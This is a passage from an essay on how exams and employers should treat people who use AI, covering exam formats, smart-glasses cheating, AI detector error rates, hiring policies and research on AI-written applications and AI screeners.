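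The philosopher J. Wang thinks Carter and Pritchard's defence of Moddy is incomplete, because much of the value of achievements comes from their difficulty, which ready access to enhancers will often reduce. Wang's alternative, summarised in Gordon and Willis's *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement and the value of achievements* (2023), is that people can show intellectual virtues in how they use an enhancer. If they use it responsibly for long enough, it may become part of their own agency. Priya's checking is a good example, whereas Tom shows no such virtue.

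Gordon and Willis criticise both defences. Carter and Pritchard show that an enhanced success *can* be a strong achievement, but critics could accept this and still say that enhancement usually makes successes less valuable. Wang's defence applies to few people because integration is demanding. The user must understand reasonably well why the enhancer is reliable, or interact with it in a continuing two-way loop, or perhaps both. Drugs will seldom meet the second requirement.

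The criticism of Carter and Pritchard also applies to AI. A law school that marks 200 scripts cannot assume they all came from people like Priya, and if most candidates work like Tom, most deserve little credit for their marks. The criticism of Wang is weaker here, since an assistant, unlike a pill, can take part in a two-way exchange. But Priya may still not know why it is reliable, and what she has learned about its mistakes may be out of date after the next update. *Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement and Cheapened Achievement* warns that integrating a drug thoroughly enough to secure the achievement risks making the user dependent on it, and the same may be true of an assistant.

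Gordon and Willis prefer to look at what people do next. Success builds confidence, and confident people attempt harder things. Solving one problem with modafinil might lead Moddy to try much harder problems than before, so her later achievements could be more ambitious even if the first was worth less. This is plausible for Priya, but Tom could become overconfident, like the medical students in the case study who relied on AI. The argument is also little help to an examiner, who has to mark the answers Priya and Tom have already given.

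The debate about credit applies only loosely to exams. If success were valuable because it was difficult, a candidate who found contract law easy would deserve fewer marks than one who struggled to the same answers, and no examiner marks that way. Clients want to know whether a lawyer can do the work, however admirable the effort was. The debate is useful for distinguishing Tom's contribution from Priya's, which an examiner needs to do to predict what each will do in practice.

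### Person, skill or finished work

The law school therefore has to decide what its mark is for. If it wants to certify what candidates know, it should test them without the assistant. Priya might still do well. Tom might fail, or he might know plenty of law and have copied out of laziness.

If graduates will always work with AI, the school might instead measure their skill in directing it. It would then have to give everyone the same assistant and include questions that the assistant gets wrong. Otherwise Tom, who copies the assistant's answers, would score as well as Priya, who checks them.

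A company that only needs a sound contract can judge the finished work. Tom's draft is as useful to it as an identical one written without AI. But the company would be unwise to hire Tom as a lawyer based on that draft.

Whichever the institution chooses, it should publish the choice before assessing anyone and state it on the result. Candidates need to know whether to study contract law or practise catching an AI assistant's mistakes. An employer who sees only "Contract law: 85" will probably assume Priya earned it alone.

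## How should exams treat candidates who use AI?

An institution that knows what its marks should measure still has to design an exam that measures it. The main options in 2026 are supervised exams without AI, exams that allow AI, oral defences of written work, and courses that secure some assessments against unauthorised AI use and allow AI in the rest. Each option favours some candidates over others.

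### Back to the exam hall

A supervised exam without AI measures what candidates can do alone in a few hours. That suits a certificate that strangers will rely on, and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a large accountancy body, has largely gone back to supervising exams in person. It used to let many candidates sit exams at home under remote supervision, but became concerned about the security of these exams "as technology evolves", according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. ACCA stopped selling remote on-demand exams in November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams into centres from March 2026, except in countries where it has no centre.

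Some trainees complained that they would have to travel much further. In PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* (2025), one described a 280-mile round trip for each exam, and others said there was no centre in Devon or Cornwall. A disabled student asked whether ACCA would make special provision. ACCA promises extra support inside its centres, but this doesn't help a candidate whose main difficulty is getting there. Other trainees, who suspected that many people had been cheating at home, stand to gain a qualification that employers trust more.

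The exception for countries without a centre is awkward, because candidates there can earn the same qualification under conditions that ACCA considers too risky elsewhere. ACCA responds that its security checks will work better with fewer remote exams to cover.

Some university teachers have also gone back to pen and paper. Michael Draper, a professor of legal education at Swansea, told Rowsell (2026, *Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI's rise?*) that he had returned to handwritten exams because he could no longer fully trust unsupervised work. Forman reported that Auckland's computer science department now mostly sets pen-and-paper tests with randomised multiple-choice questions, so that neighbours get different papers. Handwriting puts some disabled candidates at a disadvantage, and probably also many who are writing in a second language under time pressure. Multiple-choice questions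 avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether a student can build an argument.

### Letting everyone use AI

An exam that allows AI measures how well a candidate works with AI. Some philosophers defend such exams by arguing that a tool can be part of its user's mind. A simpler argument is that many candidates will have an AI assistant at work.

*Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes an experiment in a graduate statistics course at Georgia Tech in spring 2025. The instructor randomly split the class into two groups. One group could use AI in the first midterm exam and the other in the second, and both could use their notes in both exams. The exam software blocked copying and pasting to discourage students from just giving the questions to the AI. The analysis covered 112 students.

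Access to AI was associated with higher scores only when students had prepared to use it. In the first midterm, slightly more of the top scores came from the group without AI. Using AI more often or for longer did not improve students' scores, whereas use of the course materials remained a strong predictor of success. Scores therefore still depended partly on the students' own contribution, and the exam could still be used to distinguish between them. But these students used AI assistants from early 2025, and stronger assistants would leave students less to contribute.

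The Georgia Tech paper also discusses an earlier study by Xiao and colleagues of graduate exams in bioprocess engineering. AI raised scores in those exams by an average of 36%, and by more for students with disabilities and for those with no background in the subject. AI may have helped the disabled students by removing a barrier. It probably helped the students without the background by supplying knowledge they lacked, which is a problem if the exam certifies that knowledge.

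Open exams also take a lot of money and work to run well. The university has to supply the assistant, give students time to practise with it, and replace questions whenever a new version can answer them on its own. Candidates who object to using AI, or have never tried it, are likely to do worse than they would in a traditional exam.

### Asking candidates to explain their work

In an oral defence, students answer questions about work they have already submitted. This measures whether they understand it, however they produced it. The main drawback is the time it takes examiners. Questioning 200 students for 15 minutes each takes one examiner 50 hours, and adding a second examiner to each session doubles the total staff time.

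Oral exams suit people who speak better than they write, including some with dyslexia, but they are hard on anxious students and on those who need time to find the right word in a second language. The Abrahart case showed how badly compulsory interviews can harm a student with severe social anxiety.

Making students defend their work is worse still when the defence doubles as a disciplinary hearing. Students at Lincoln University had to defend theirs through live coding, and their lecturer planned to report anyone he judged to have used AI. One student complained of an atmosphere of "one slip and you're guilty", according to Futurism's *Hater Grader*. In *GenAI and assessment*, the political philosopher Andrei Poama argues that if two students have broken the same rule, the one who bluffs well is more likely to get away with it than the one who is sorry.

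A university could avoid some of this by questioning every student as a normal, marked part of the course, so that being questioned does not imply an accusation. It would still have to offer an alternative, such as supervised written questions, to students who cannot show what they know by talking.

### Securing some marks and opening the rest

From 2027, every course at the University of Auckland will label its assessments "Lane 1" or "Lane 2", according to the university's *Advice for students on using Artificial Intelligence*. Many courses began using the labels in 2026. Lane 1 assessments are secure, while in Lane 2 students may use AI freely but remain responsible for what they submit. A course can therefore test unaided knowledge in one assessment and skill with AI in another, and students know in advance which kind each assessment is.

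However, combining the two marks can hide how a student did in the secure exam. If the secure exam counts for 40% of the grade and open coursework for 60%, a student who scores 30 in the exam and 80 in the coursework gets 60 overall. An employer who sees only the 60 cannot tell that she knows little without AI. The university could print both marks or require a pass in the exam. Requiring a pass makes the certificate more reliable, but an anxious student who has worked well all year can then fail because of one bad morning, so resits matter more.

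### Can anyone enforce a ban on wearables?

Both the exam hall and Lane 1 depend on keeping AI out. In summer 2025, exam boards in England issued penalties in 5,025 cases of student malpractice at GCSE and A level, the main exams at 16 and 18. This was 2.5% fewer than the year before, according to Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). Phones and other communication devices featured in 2,225 of these cases, up from 2,140, while plagiarism involving AI featured in only 100, up from 85.

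These figures are a poor guide to how much cheating happens. They count only what staff noticed and exam boards could prove, and a student commits the device offence just by bringing a phone into the room. In the vocational and technical courses that count in England's school and college performance tables, exam boards found 320 cases of AI plagiarism in a year (FE Week, 2026). The number may be higher there because students do more coursework, which is easier to hand over to AI.

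Staff have sometimes spotted smart glasses more or less by luck. Liu reported that proctors at a medical school entrance exam in Taiwan noticed a candidate staring oddly at the paper, inspected the candidate's glasses and found that the frame was giving off heat. National Taiwan University voided the score, according to the OECD's *AI Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Taiwan University Entrance Exam* (2026). At Auckland, an invigilator noticed the student's glasses. Thomas Corbin, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told Times Higher Education that most known cases were "just happenstance".

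Corbin, Sue Sharpe and Phillip Dawson go further in *On AI glasses and wearable AI in assessment* (2026). Corbin summarises their argument in Deakin University's *The exam hall may not save assessment from AI* (2026). Universities have responded to ChatGPT by holding exams in rooms where students don't have access to it. This works only if invigilators can tell what the student is doing from what the AI is doing, and if using AI leaves a visible trace. Both are usually true of phones. But people look through AI glasses much as they would through ordinary glasses, so wearers stop noticing the device and observers see nothing unusual.

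The paper concludes that an unenforceable ban produces an "enforcement illusion". Its main objection is that the university keeps describing the exam room as free of AI without a reliable basis, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026). Corbin suggests the solution "might just be to stop doing exams".

The paper is right that a university should not promise what it cannot check. But marks can still be useful even if some candidates use AI. An employer can learn a lot from the results if one candidate in 100 has hidden help, but much less if 40 do. The argument for giving up exams therefore depends on how many people cheat, which nobody knows. Corbin himself wrote in June 2026 that wearable AI was neither widespread nor "all that capable", though the glasses tested in Hong Kong were capable enough. Meta's partner sold seven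 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, so the number of potential users is growing quickly.

### Who pays for a ban that leaks?

A ban that some people can break without being caught does the most harm to those who obey it. Suppose 200 equally able candidates compete for 100 places, so each has a 50% chance. If 20 of them wear AI glasses undetected and all 20 get in, the other 180 compete for the remaining 80 places, with a 44% chance each. Their chance would have been 50% if nobody or everybody had worn the glasses. If 100 candidates cheated and all got in, no honest candidate would get a place.

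An exam board that asks candidates to give up an advantage therefore owes them a serious effort to stop others from taking it. If inspections cut the number of cheats in the example from 20 to two, an honest candidate's chance of a place rises to 49.5%, so even an imperfect ban can protect honest candidates fairly well. Lifting the ban instead would restore equal chances, but in a real exam, where candidates differ in ability, most of the places could then depend on luck.

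China takes strict measures to keep smart devices out of the *gaokao*, its national college entrance exam. About 12.9 million people registered for the June 2026 exam. In Guangdong, candidates had to take off their glasses and place them on a desk for inspection under video surveillance, according to the Hunan provincial government's *Multiple Regions Update Gaokao Security Rules* (2026). The education ministry warned that merely bringing smart glasses or a phone into the room counted as cheating, and anyone caught with such a device loses their scores in every subject.

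Chinese technology companies have helped by limiting their products. During the 2025 exam, they switched off functions such as picture recognition in Alibaba's Qwen and other popular chatbots (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*). AI platforms planned to block question-solving features again in 2026. Some Chinese internet users asked whether this was necessary when exam sites already had signal jammers, while many others thought it inevitable (Asia Business Daily, 2026, *AI Also Pauses*). The restrictions inconvenience millions of people who aren't sitting the exam, though only for a few days.

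Disabled candidates can lose much more from a ban on smart glasses. Inner Mongolia's exam authority told people who rely on smart eyewear to bring ordinary prescription glasses, and said they would be responsible for any effect on their performance. People who are blind or have impaired vision often use glasses with cameras, according to Monash University's *PAAIR challenge conversation*, and ordinary glasses can't read a page aloud to them. Auckland tapes over the camera instead, which is less strict but would not help these candidates either. An exam centre could lend them an approved reading device with no internet connection.

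Inspections can also humiliate people. Corbin asks what an examiner should do when a Muslim student arrives in a headdress, or another student has hearing aids that might contain AI. Jha warns that such close scrutiny may discriminate against disabled people and those who follow religious dress rules. Inspecting everyone, as Guangdong does with glasses, avoids singling people out on suspicion, but asking someone to remove a headscarf is more intrusive than asking them to remove a pair of glasses.

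### Bans as deterrents

Supporters of bans could reply that a rule can work without catching every offender. In *Letter to Exam Board CEOs from Sir Ian Bauckham March 2026*, Bauckham (2026) told England's exam boards to use their sanctions fully, as "a strong signal that malpractice will not be tolerated". In 1,125 cases in 2025, students lost an entire GCSE or A level. A student who thinks the chance of getting caught is small may still not want to risk losing a qualification.

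It is hard to tell how well the penalties work. Device cases rose by 4% in 2025, but invigilators may have become more vigilant, and there are no figures for how many students left their phones at home because they feared being penalised.

A ban also tells candidates what is expected of them. Many people follow rules they could safely break, but they have to know the rules first. A ban also lets an institution act on evidence that turns up later. The Korean tax service, for example, could annul the top scorer's result after he confessed.

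This is a good defence of having the rule, and is compatible with much of what Corbin and his colleagues say. An exam board can honestly say that it forbids AI and punishes candidates it catches using it, but it shouldn't tell employers that no candidate used it.

America's two largest school districts have adopted bans for a different reason. In September 2026 New York City began a one-year ban on generative AI at school for nearly 600,000 pupils up to 8th grade, when most are 13 or 14. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The city makes exceptions for disabled pupils who use assistive technology and for multilingual learners. Up to 50,000 high school students can use approved AI tools in supervised trials.

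Los Angeles went further and suspended access to AI tools for all its students for the 2026–27 school year, K-12 Dive reported. Before the suspension, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after some training. The new rule covers school devices, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), so it does not stop students from using AI at home.

Neither district can shut AI out completely. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) quotes Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, as saying that generative AI is now part of so many products that it is "hard to disentangle". Los Angeles, for instance, tells students not to interact with the AI summaries that appear above their search results. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, called it "a lazy argument" that schools therefore shouldn't try to keep AI out.

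Clancy is probably right where the aim is learning. A child who writes most of her own essays gets most of the practice that the ban protects, even if she sometimes reads an AI summary. A classmate who breaks the rule mainly harms himself. But in a competitive exam, each person who breaks the rule may take another candidate's place.

### How many of the accused are innocent?

Coursework has no invigilator, so some universities have used AI detectors, programs that estimate from the text alone whether AI wrote it. Suppose a university runs 1,000 scripts through a detector and 100 of the students used forbidden help. The detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

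| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used forbidden help | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Did not | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The university accuses 98 students, of whom 18 are innocent. That is 18% of the accused, even though the detector wrongly flags only 2% of honest students.

That share depends heavily on how many students cheat. If only ten of the 1,000 students had used forbidden help, the same detector would flag eight of them and about 20 honest students, so roughly 70% of the accused would be innocent. If 500 had used it, about 2% of the accused would be innocent. Since universities don't know how many of their students cheat, they can't tell how much to trust an accusation even when they know the detector's error rates.

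Some real detectors have done much worse than this one. When OpenAI released its own in 2023, it said the detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, the university in the example would accuse 107 students, 81 of them innocent. OpenAI withdrew the detector within months because of its low accuracy.

AI detectors' errors can also fall mainly on one group. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. According to the researchers, this happened because detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words.

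These results are more than three years old, and detectors and AI writing have both changed a great deal since, so they can't be used to estimate the error rates of today's products. But they show why an average error rate can mislead. Suppose that 100 of the 900 honest students in the example write in a second language, and that the detector wrongly flags 10% of them but only 1% of the other 800. It would still wrongly flag 18 honest students, an average of 2%, but ten of them would be second-language writers, who make up only a ninth of the honest students. A university should therefore ask for error rates for each group before it buys a detector.

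Students wrongly accused of using AI may have no way to prove their innocence. RNZ (2025) reported that when a paramedic student at the Australian Catholic University asked for more evidence of AI use, the university sent back a copy of the assignment that was identical to the detector's report but without the highlighting. Internal documents showed that the university had known about problems with Turnitin's detector for more than a year before dropping it in March 2025. In New Zealand, Massey University stopped using detection software, which it considered unreliable, and Auckland and Victoria don't use it either, according to RNZ's *Universities give up using software to detect AI in students' work* (2025).

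Universities that stop using AI detectors can still wrongly accuse students. The University of Canterbury had allowed a student with Asperger's syndrome and ADHD to use a computer for spell-checking in exams, then accused him of going online during one. It took six weeks to clear him. He said the stress had damaged his health, and he abandoned his degree, as RNZ's *Neurodivergent student quits University of Canterbury after being accused of cheating* (2025) reported. An accommodation can attract suspicion, so a university that allows a computer should make sure beforehand that it can check how the student used it.

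A second check helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose the university interviews the 98 students the detector flagged, and the interviews clear 90% of the innocent and 20% of the guilty. It would then punish 64 guilty students and about two innocent ones. But the interview may not be independent. A student whose simple English triggered the detector may also hesitate when speaking, and an examiner may take the hesitation as a sign of guilt. Drafts and notes are better evidence in such cases, although honest students may not have kept them. The university makes the accusation, so it should bear the burden of proof, and a detector's score alone should not meet that burden.

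### Who should write the rules?

Staff and students at Leiden University in the Netherlands have tried to answer this question together through a project called FAIR-ASSESS. They examine the burdens and benefits each AI rule creates and whether it distributes them fairly among students and teachers. Poama, the project's founder, suggests for example that men and women might differ in how far they obey a general ban on AI in take-home work. If so, one sex would receive a disproportionate share of the undeserved grades.

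Forty-seven participants from all seven faculties of Leiden University met for four half-day sessions in early 2026. They heard about research on AI in assessment, discussed cases, and proposed and voted on 32 rules and 27 recommendations. They wanted the university to ban AI detectors in assessment and to base every final grade on at least one method that is "GenAI-proof". They also proposed that no student should have to use AI in an assessment.

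Requiring one secure method is sensible, and it resembles Auckland's two lanes. But if Corbin and his colleagues are right about wearables, no method can fully exclude AI, so "reasonably secure" would be a more accurate standard. The right to refuse AI seems to need an exception for courses that train people to check an AI assistant's work, because they cannot assess that skill in a student who won't use one.

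The ban on detectors protects innocent students, but it leaves teachers to rely on their own suspicions, which may also be biased and which nobody has tested on 1,000 scripts. An assembly without employers, patients and clients may also put too little weight on whether graduates can do the job. Students and teachers bear most of the burdens, but these other groups rely on the grades.

Akbari (2024) proposes a more centralised approach in *The AI Cheating Crisis*, suggesting that education may soon need a body like the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) to define cheating with AI and set standards for preventing and detecting it. WADA was created in 1999 as a result of a scandal the year before, when French customs officers found banned drugs in a Festina cycling team car on its way to the Tour de France. It gave sport a single list of banned substances and common standards for detecting them.

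Akbari also argues that a rich college can replace a vulnerable online test with a research project or a supervised exam, but a community college with one part-time teacher for hundreds of students cannot. Employers might then trust only degrees from expensive institutions. Common standards could at least let a cheap college prove that its exams were secure, although they would not cover the cost of invigilators.

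The comparison with doping has several weaknesses. A laboratory can test an athlete's blood for drugs, but a finished essay contains no equivalent trace, and Akbari accepts that AI detectors are easy to fool. Sports authorities also ban drugs partly to protect athletes' health, which is not the main worry about AI in exams. Akbari offers other reasons for a ban, including the value of learning to write for oneself and the danger of unqualified nurses.

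A single list of banned aids would not work well for exams either. A steroid gives a cyclist a similar advantage in every race, but a calculator defeats the purpose of an arithmetic test and improves a physics exam. The agency would have to let each exam board say what its exam measures, so the boards would make most of the important decisions. The UK's boards already share common rules through JCQ without an international agency.

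The case for an agency is stronger if it leaves the choice of permitted aids to exam boards and concentrates on evidence. It could test AI detectors, publish their error rates for second-language writers, and hear appeals from students like the one in Australia who asked for proof and received only their own assignment.

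## How should employers treat applicants who use AI?

Unlike exam boards, which can supervise candidates in a hall, employers usually first meet applicants through documents written unsupervised at home. An exam mark also has to be useful to people who don't know the candidate, whereas employers only need to find someone who can do the job they are filling, and they may want that person to use AI every day. Some employers therefore set different rules on AI use for different stages of the same application.

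### From the application form to the interview

Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, at first banned applicants from using AI. On its application forms in February 2025, it encouraged people to use AI once they had the job but added "please do not use AI assistants during the application process", according to 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications*.

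Five months later the company replaced the ban with rules for each stage of hiring, which it published in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025). Applicants should write the first draft of their application themselves and may then use Claude to refine it. For example, an applicant may ask Claude how to quantify the results of a project she led, but may not have it invent experience. Applicants may also use Claude to prepare for interviews, but they must work without AI in take-home tasks and live interviews unless the company says otherwise.

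Fortune (2025) suggested several reasons why Anthropic replaced its ban on applicants using AI: the ban was hard to enforce, the new rules get candidates using the company's product, and Anthropic itself uses Claude to write job descriptions and improve interview questions. The new rules are also hard to enforce, since nobody can check who wrote a first draft. They mainly help honest applicants who want to know what is allowed.

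Other employers have treated staff and applicants differently. In 2025 Goldman Sachs gave its employees an AI assistant and told some student applicants not to use ChatGPT in interviews. Google and McKinsey brought back some face-to-face interviews that year, which makes it harder for applicants to secretly use AI.

For take-home work, some employers care more about whether applicants understand what they submit than about whether they used AI. Sonar, a company that makes software for checking code, accepts AI as a "thought partner" in written exercises, according to its *Our Philosophy*. Applicants must be able to explain the result and must admit to using AI if asked.

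The biggest change is in interviews for programmers. The design software company Canva now expects many engineering candidates to use AI tools in technical interviews, as Newton explained in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*. Google planned a pilot for the second half of 2026 in which candidates use an AI assistant to find bugs in existing code and improve it. Interviewers grade their "AI fluency", including how well they check the assistant's output, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*. By October, Google required AI fluency for software engineering jobs, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Google diz que fluência em IA agora é exigida*.

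Employers' practices still vary a lot. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells interview software, 34% of hiring leaders said they did not allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, cites this figure but warns against treating a vendor's survey as a precise measure of the industry.

### Is it hypocritical to ban AI from the interview?

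According to the headline of O'Bannon's *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (2026), 82% of employers are wary of candidates who use AI. Applicants who are barred from using AI could fairly ask why employers may use it.

One argument is that employers who screen applications with AI can still forbid applicants to use it, because the employer isn't being assessed. Similarly, a teacher who marks with an answer key can forbid pupils to bring one. But this doesn't justify wasting applicants' time. If an employer's software rejects a letter in seconds, it is unreasonable to demand that applicants spend an evening writing it without AI.

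A more serious objection is that an interview should resemble the job. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, according to Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). A candidate who writes elegant code from memory may not be good at checking code written by AI.

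Employers who ban AI can argue that an interview shows only a small sample of a candidate's judgement, and that AI can hide it. IEEE Spectrum's *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews* (2026) describes an interviewer who let candidates use any AI assistant and found that around 20% could not explain how their own solutions worked. One candidate submitted correct code but couldn't say what its first line did. He would have passed if judged only on his code, but the interviewer discovered the problem by asking a simple question, without banning AI.

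Both sides are partly right, because an interview can resemble the job and still reveal little about the candidate. Suppose a firm wants a programmer who will notice when AI-written payment code charges a customer twice. If candidates may use an assistant that always finds this bug, they will all find it, and the firm will learn almost nothing about them. It could instead plant a bug that the assistant misses and still let candidates use the assistant. Or it could give them the faulty code without the assistant, which would still test their judgement on the kind of material the job involves.

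GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, asks applicants to review code in its interview. AI can now find 90–99% of common code issues, according to GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group*. The company concluded that the interview mostly measured skills "that AI has commoditised", and it plans to test design judgement and the ability to check results. A theoretical paper, *Performance Manipulation* (2026), supports this approach. In its model, cheap AI help makes strong and weak candidates look the same only if employers keep the same tests. Tests that reward creative work over routine work can still separate them, at least until AI can do the creative part as well.

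Many recruiters value skill with AI. In a hiring experiment, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters who often used AI themselves especially favored candidates who listed AI skills. Their chance of inviting such a candidate to interview for a software engineering job approached 75%. An employer who wants this skill can, without contradiction, distrust an application that AI may have written.

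### How a signal fails

Economists call a cover letter a signal because employers use it to infer abilities they cannot observe. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal works if able people can produce it more easily than others can.

Suppose an able programmer needs one hour to write a letter that deals with the details of a job, and a weaker one needs three. Each would spend up to two hours to get an interview, so only the able programmer writes a letter, and the employer can safely interview whoever sends one. Once both have an AI assistant that writes the letter in five minutes, both send one, and the employer can no longer tell them apart by their letters. Neither can stop sending letters, though, because an application without one now looks careless.

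Good writing might also help simply because it makes an applicant's real experience easier to understand. Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, call this the "clarity view" and test it against the "signaling view". In June and July 2021, they randomly offered a writing tool to half of 480,948 people joining an online job market. The tool underlined spelling and grammar mistakes and suggested clearer wording.

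People who were offered the tool were 8% more likely to be hired. Employers later gave the two groups almost identical private ratings, 8.84 out of 10 for those offered the tool and 8.835 for the others, which suggests that the tool hadn't disguised poor workers as good ones.

This result is encouraging but not conclusive. Most of the hired workers who had the tool would have been hired without it, and only about one in 14 was hired because of it. If employers had rated those extra workers one point lower, the group's average rating would have fallen by only about 0.07, which is within the margin of error. Van Inwegen and colleagues were more confident that they would have detected such a drop. The tool also only corrected what applicants had written, and could not read a job advertisement and write a suitable reply.

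### What happened when AI wrote the letters

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied tools that can do this. They analysed about 2.7 million applications submitted for small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored how closely each application addressed the job.

Before ChatGPT appeared, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting their bid by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value such tailoring, because it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Yet it took little time, as workers applied on average less than a minute and a half after opening an advertisement. After AI tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would finish.

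Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written applications conveyed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired less able workers but paid them less. The simulation doesn't measure how much AI has already changed hiring.

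Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers responded when the same website launched its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The researchers compared workers with and without access, using data on 5.8 million applications over eight months.

The AI tool made letters much more tailored, and helped weaker writers most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, but this result was not robust. Most workers hardly changed the AI's draft, but those who spent longer editing it were more likely to get an offer.

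Employers turned instead to workers' records on the site, and the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of people hired or in their wages. This is consistent with the simulation, because the same number of jobs can go to different people. A worker's record may be a poor substitute for a good letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that records and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that letters had revealed.

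### Who gains and who loses

Able newcomers probably lose most, because they have no record and a careful letter used to be one of the few ways they could show their ability. People who write their own letters lose too. Cui and colleagues found that tailoring counted for less even in letters written without the website's tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. In the simulation, able workers also suffered because they tended to charge more, which is harder to justify to an employer who can't see that they are better.

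Established workers gain, as do weaker writers and people who compete on price. But letters that are easy to write can create more work for everyone. In Galdin and Silbert's data, jobs received an average of 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and each application became less than half as likely to succeed. AI may not have caused all of this change, but it makes applying easier.

Some able people gain as well. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, explain why with a model that can be put roughly like this:

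*quality of the letter = effort + expertise + boost from AI + luck*

How well letters help employers distinguish applicants depends on whose letters AI improves most. Leaving effort and luck aside, suppose Ana's expertise is worth eight points and Ben's four. If AI adds one point to her letter and four to his, they score nine and eight, and an employer can barely distinguish them. If it adds four to hers and one to his, they score 12 and five, and Ana is easier to spot than before. If AI helped Ben so much that his letter was reliably better than hers, an employer who knew this could still identify Ana by choosing the worse letter.

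Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged how expert each writer was. When writers had access to ChatGPT, the evaluators made 4–9% more errors on average and wanted more evidence of other kinds, such as background checks. But they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately, because ChatGPT helped the experts among those writers more than the non-experts. A ban on AI in application letters would therefore make it harder for an engineer who knows her subject but struggles with English to show what she knows.

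### When AI reads the letters too

Employers increasingly use AI to screen applications, so applicants now have to consider which AI assistant's writing will score best. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before generative AI became common and had several language models write their own versions. When the same models compared the versions, most of the models strongly favored their own over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

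The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the screener were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. DeepSeek-V3 also preferred its own writing to another model's, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this question with newer models in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models screened the letters, scoring them out of ten. When the screeners saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small free model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below average. The screeners mostly gave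 higher scores to letters that stayed close to the job advertisement.

The differences shrank once the screeners also saw the candidates' CVs, and the best writer's lead over the average fell to 0.12 points. But small differences can still matter near a cut-off. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates used Llama and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two of the stronger candidates then lost their places on a shortlist of 25 because of the choice of model. Random variation in the scores displaced another two or so even when everyone used the same model.

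Pagan and colleagues worry that this harms people who cannot pay for a better model. The harm may be smaller than they fear, since AI companies offer free versions of much stronger chatbots. People who use no AI probably lose more, as the study by Xu and colleagues suggests. Their results are older and may not hold for current models, but the general problem persists. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) lists AI-polished prose among the features that made AI screeners' judgements least stable, although the applicants' competence had not changed.

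Employers can reduce the bias by telling the screeners to ignore where a résumé came from, or by combining the screeners' votes with those of smaller models. Xu and colleagues cut the preference for AI text over human text by 17–63% with these methods. Employers could also have the software extract facts such as qualifications and years of experience, and score only those. Google DeepMind encourages applicants to fill out a special form in case the company's AI screens them out, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s AI Team Tells Job Seekers Its HR Filters Are Unreliable* (2026). This safeguard is useful mainly to applicants who hear about it.

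### Ban it, ask about it or supply it

A ban on AI can make a signal informative again if people obey it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research finding that after the programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned AI-written content, answers became longer and showed more expertise, although fewer people took part. Employers can enforce a ban fairly well in face-to-face interviews and see how candidates reason without help. Everyone then works under the same conditions, except disabled applicants who are entitled to adjustments.

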